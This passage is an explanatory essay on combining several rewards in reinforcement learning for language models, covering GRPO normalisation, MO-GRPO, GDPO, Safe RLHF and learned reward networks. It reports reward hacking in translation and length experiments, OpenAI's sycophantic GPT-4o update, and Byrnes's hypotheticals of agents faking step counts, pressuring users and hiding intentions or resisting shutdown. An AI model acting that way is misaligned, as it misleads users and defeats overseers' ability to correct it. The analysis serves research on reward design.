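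This changes how much a term matters from one prompt to the next. One example is the reward of 0.9 for accuracy and 0.1 for format, with four answers per prompt. On an easy question, all four are correct but only two have the right format, so the rewards are 1, 1, 0.9 and 0.9. On a harder question, all four have the right format but only two are correct, so the rewards are 1, 1, 0.1 and 0.1. In both cases the advantages are 0.87 for the better pair and −0.87 for the other, so a difference in format affects the update as much as a difference in correctness, even though format has a ninth of the weight. As the model improves and more groups contain only correct answers, the minor terms determine more of the updates.

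Dividing all the rewards within a single group by the same number doesn't change how much of one goal makes up for a loss in another. But as in any weighted sum, a term counts for more if it varies more. For example, a designer might give 2 points for a correct translation and 1 for each point on a ten-point readability scale.

| Answer | Correct? | Readability | Reward | GRPO advantage | Advantage if each term is normalised first |
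|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 3 | 5 | −0.46 | 0.99 |
| B | yes | 4 | 6 | 0 | 1.36 |
| C | no | 9 | 9 | 1.39 | −0.25 |
| D | no | 4 | 4 | −0.93 | −2.10 |

GRPO strongly reinforces answer C, which is wrong but easy to read. Correctness has twice the weight of readability, but it can change the reward by only 2 points, while readability changes it by as much as 6. Dividing each term by its own standard deviation before applying the weights of 2 and 1, as in the last column, gives the two correct answers the highest scores.

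Ichihara and colleagues prove that, with very large groups and uncorrelated rewards, the correlation between one reward and the advantage is that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their total has a standard deviation of √26, or about 5.1. The correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the first reward has very little effect on training. Normalising the two rewards separately makes both correlations 0.71.

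### Normalising each reward separately

Ichihara and colleagues propose MO-GRPO, which normalises each reward within the group and adds the results with equal weights. They tested it on translation, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. When they trained a small Llama model with ordinary GRPO to translate English into Japanese, its readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 and its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In an example from the paper, the model avoided difficult Japanese by writing simple English. With MO-GRPO, readability rose to 0.69 and accuracy to 0.66.

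The same thing happened with translation into Chinese. Ichihara and colleagues then tried to fix the reward itself by adding a large penalty for text in the wrong language. The language model GPT-4o-mini compared the translations with the untrained model's.

| Llama model | Not in Chinese | Preferred to untrained model | Not in Chinese, with penalty | Preferred, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
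| Untrained | 14.7% | 50% | 14.7% | 50% |
| GRPO | 68.7% | 33.2% | 1.2% | 71.5% |
| MO-GRPO | 5.6% | 71.7% | 0.6% | 74.0% |

With the penalty, GRPO did nearly as well as MO-GRPO. The original reward had failed to check the language of the translation, and normalisation had mostly made that omission harder to exploit. In another test, the researchers estimated each reward's scale once, before training, and used that estimate throughout. This also prevented the problem, which suggests that sensible units matter more than recalculating the scale for every group. (They warn that a scale estimated on one set of texts may not suit another.)

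Normalising each reward overrides any exchange rates that a designer has carefully chosen. Under MO-GRPO, multiplying one reward by ten has no effect, so if the rewards were prices in dollars, the method would discard the prices. The value of a correct answer also depends on how many answers in the group are correct. In a group of eight, the gap in normalised score between right and wrong answers is 2.8 if one is correct but 1.9 if four are. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights are a problem when some goals matter more than others, and they leave other weightings to later work. They also relied on automatic judges instead of people.

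Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, use the same kind of normalisation but apply the designer's weights afterwards. They then rescale the advantages across the whole batch of prompts so that adding rewards doesn't make the updates larger. They argue that GRPO loses information. Suppose there are two yes-or-no rewards and two answers per prompt, and the first answer earns nothing. GRPO's advantages are −0.71 and 0.71 whether the second answer earns one reward or both. GDPO's advantages, before the batch rescaling, are −0.71 and 0.71 if the second answer earns one reward, and −1.41 and 1.41 if it earns both.

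Liu and colleagues also claim that GDPO is better when every answer has the same total reward. In their example, two of three answers earn only the first reward, and the third earns only the second. But with equal weights, the two normalised scores cancel for each answer, so GDPO's combined advantage is also zero.

In the paper's experiments, GDPO usually did better than GRPO. Two small models were trained to call software tools, with five runs for each method. With GDPO, the smaller model had an average accuracy of 32.8%, and 80.7% of its outputs had the correct format, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO. When the only change to GRPO was to remove the division by the standard deviation, the model still learned to call tools about as well, but none of its outputs had the correct format. On coding tasks with three rewards, GDPO passed about as many tests as GRPO, with fewer overlong answers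 and fewer bugs.

Other researchers have adopted the method. *APE* (2026) uses it to train an agent that improves prompts for image generators, and *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses it for a search agent.

### When a lower weight changes nothing

Liu and colleagues also trained models on maths problems, giving them 1 point for a correct answer and another for using no more than 4,000 tokens. The models quickly learned to meet the length limit, which was easier. Within about 100 training steps, a 1.5-billion-parameter model was earning almost the full length reward, but its accuracy had dropped. Accuracy later recovered, more fully with GDPO than with GRPO.

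Liu and colleagues lowered the weight on the length reward to make a 7-billion-parameter model prioritise correctness. Lowering it to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a difficult maths competition, by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share clearly rose only at 0.25. They conclude that a model tends to optimise for the easier reward unless the weights differ enough to offset the difference in difficulty.

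The reward as written may also explain this result. A model that goes over the limit loses the whole length reward. With a weight of 0.5, going over therefore raises the expected reward only if the extra reasoning makes a correct answer more than 50 percentage points more likely, which is probably true of few problems. With a weight of 0.25, the gain only has to exceed 25 points. The model could be following the weights quite well without having reached the point where the best behaviour changes, like the delivery robot that takes the same route at 11 and 79 Wh per minute.

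Liu and colleagues got better results when they gave the length point only if the answer was also correct. Suppose a hard problem has a 10% chance of a correct answer within the limit and a 30% chance beyond it. Under the original rule, a short answer earns 1.1 points on average and a long one 0.3. Under the new rule, the short answer earns 0.2 and the long one still earns 0.3, so the model does better by reasoning for longer. On an easy problem, where a short answer is right 90% of the time, a short answer still earns more.

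| Training of the 7-billion-parameter model | Accuracy on AIME | Answers over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, length point for any short answer | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, length point for any short answer | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length point only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length point only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The new rule multiplies correctness by brevity, similar to the product in Keeney and Raiffa's score for a taxi that must arrive without a collision. Under this rule, lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of overlong answers, as expected. The differences in accuracy are less certain because the 2024 AIME has only 30 problems. The 4.4-point gap between the last two rows amounts to little more than one problem, although the researchers sampled 16 answers to each problem.

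### Safety as a limit

In a weighted sum, enough helpfulness can make up for any amount of harm. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) is an attempt to avoid this. Raters judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and the researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harmlessness judgements. They then trained the language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average cost below a limit, using the Lagrangian method to set the weight on harm.

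Separate judgements also solve part of the problem with pooled ratings, because a rater comparing a detailed but dangerous answer with a polite refusal no longer has to weigh helpfulness against safety.

However, a limit on an average still allows trade-offs between prompts. Suppose the cost model gives −1 to a safe answer and +9 to a very dangerous one, and the average must not exceed zero. Nine harmless answers about cooking would then offset one dangerous answer about explosives. A later method, *Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024), prevents this by penalising violations on each prompt separately. This is closer to what most people mean by a safety limit, but it also makes the cost model's mistakes matter more, because a wrong score on one prompt is no longer averaged with the others.

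### The flattering update to ChatGPT

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI attributes the sycophancy to a combination of changes. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new reward probably also encouraged sycophancy.

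Small additions can combine like this without anyone touching the original weight. Suppose the main reward puts a flattering answer 1 point below a candid one. A new signal that favours flattery by 0.6 points leaves the candid answer ahead by 0.4, and so does a second change of the same size. With both, the flattering answer leads by 0.2. A developer who tested the changes one at a time would have found nothing wrong. (These numbers are only an illustration, since OpenAI hasn't published the real ones.)

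The checks before release partly measured the same thing as the new reward. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other signs of what they liked. A model trained to earn those ratings could be expected to do well in this trial. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive results from users, a decision it later called wrong.

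OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That would change how much pleasing someone now counts relative to helping them later. In a fuller account published on 2 May, the company promised something closer to a limit, under which problems with a model's behaviour could block a launch even when user ratings were good. A limit seems the better safeguard here, because it doesn't depend on how many other signals developers later add to the reward.

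This is the company's own early assessment. The company published no experiment that removed one change at a time, so it is unclear how much of the sycophancy came from the user ratings. The search model in *What Broke & Why*, described earlier, is a smaller case from 2026. Added points for format and citations raised its reward while its accuracy fell.

### Letting a network choose the weights

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) expect future agents to learn mainly from the effects of their actions instead of from people's judgements of their answers. They call rewards based on these effects grounded. For example, a heart monitor can help show whether a fitness plan worked, which a rater reading the plan beforehand can only guess. Silver and Sutton list dozens of measurable quantities that could serve as rewards, including profit, exam results, energy consumption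 and carbon dioxide levels.

Silver and Sutton suggest using a neural network to combine several measures into a reward, because a single measure wouldn't let people direct an agent towards whatever they want. The network would take in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, and output one number. If the user asked for help getting fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user would also report how satisfied they were, and the network would adjust the combination to improve those reports. Learning would therefore happen at two levels, with the agent maximising the current reward and the network changing that reward to suit the user.

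Suppose the network starts by giving 1 point per 1,000 steps and 2 points per hour of sleep. The agent persuades the user to get up two hours early and walk 12,000 steps, which gains 12 points and loses 4. When the exhausted user complains, the network raises the reward for sleep above 6 points an hour, so the early walks now lower the total reward. In effect, the network automates the trial and error by which designers already tune rewards, and nobody has to know beforehand how many steps an hour of sleep is worth.

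Silver and Sutton argue that this could make agents safer, because the reward could change at the first signs of human concern. They admit that perfect alignment isn't guaranteed. In a podcast, Silver said that he didn't claim to have the answers and that the idea needed an enormous amount of research.

Byrnes (2025) objects in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that choosing between combinations of measures doesn't help if every combination is dangerous. An agent rewarded for the user's steps could attach the step counter to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise. An agent rewarded for positive feedback could pressure the user into giving it. Byrnes uses the phrase "100-dimensional snake pit" for the range of possible rewards when a hypothetical network sets 100 coefficients on 100 measures.

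In the paint shaker example, the reward measures the wrong thing, and changing the weight on steps won't fix that. The user's reports might fix it, since a user who isn't getting fitter can say so. Silver and Sutton's proposal therefore depends heavily on those reports being honest and on the agent being unable to control them. Byrnes accepts that developers can currently correct a bad reward after seeing what an agent does. He expects this to fail once an agent can plan well enough to anticipate the correction and hide its intentions or prevent anyone from switching it off.

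A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested that companies may have to solve reward hacking anyway to build very capable systems, and that the same tools would then help with safety. Byrnes replied that companies could probably fix current models' dishonesty with ordinary debugging, but that he was concerned about future systems that rely much more on reinforcement learning. The fitness agent above can't be used to test that prediction because it can only make suggestions.

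The proposal still leaves a practical gap for less powerful agents. The blog post *Experience Is More Than Reward* points out that Silver and Sutton don't explain which signal should take priority when two conflict. User satisfaction can settle such conflicts only if users notice the consequences and can tell what caused them. Someone who sleeps badly after an early walk will probably complain the same day, but if the agent's advice slowly damages their knees, they may keep reporting satisfaction for years.
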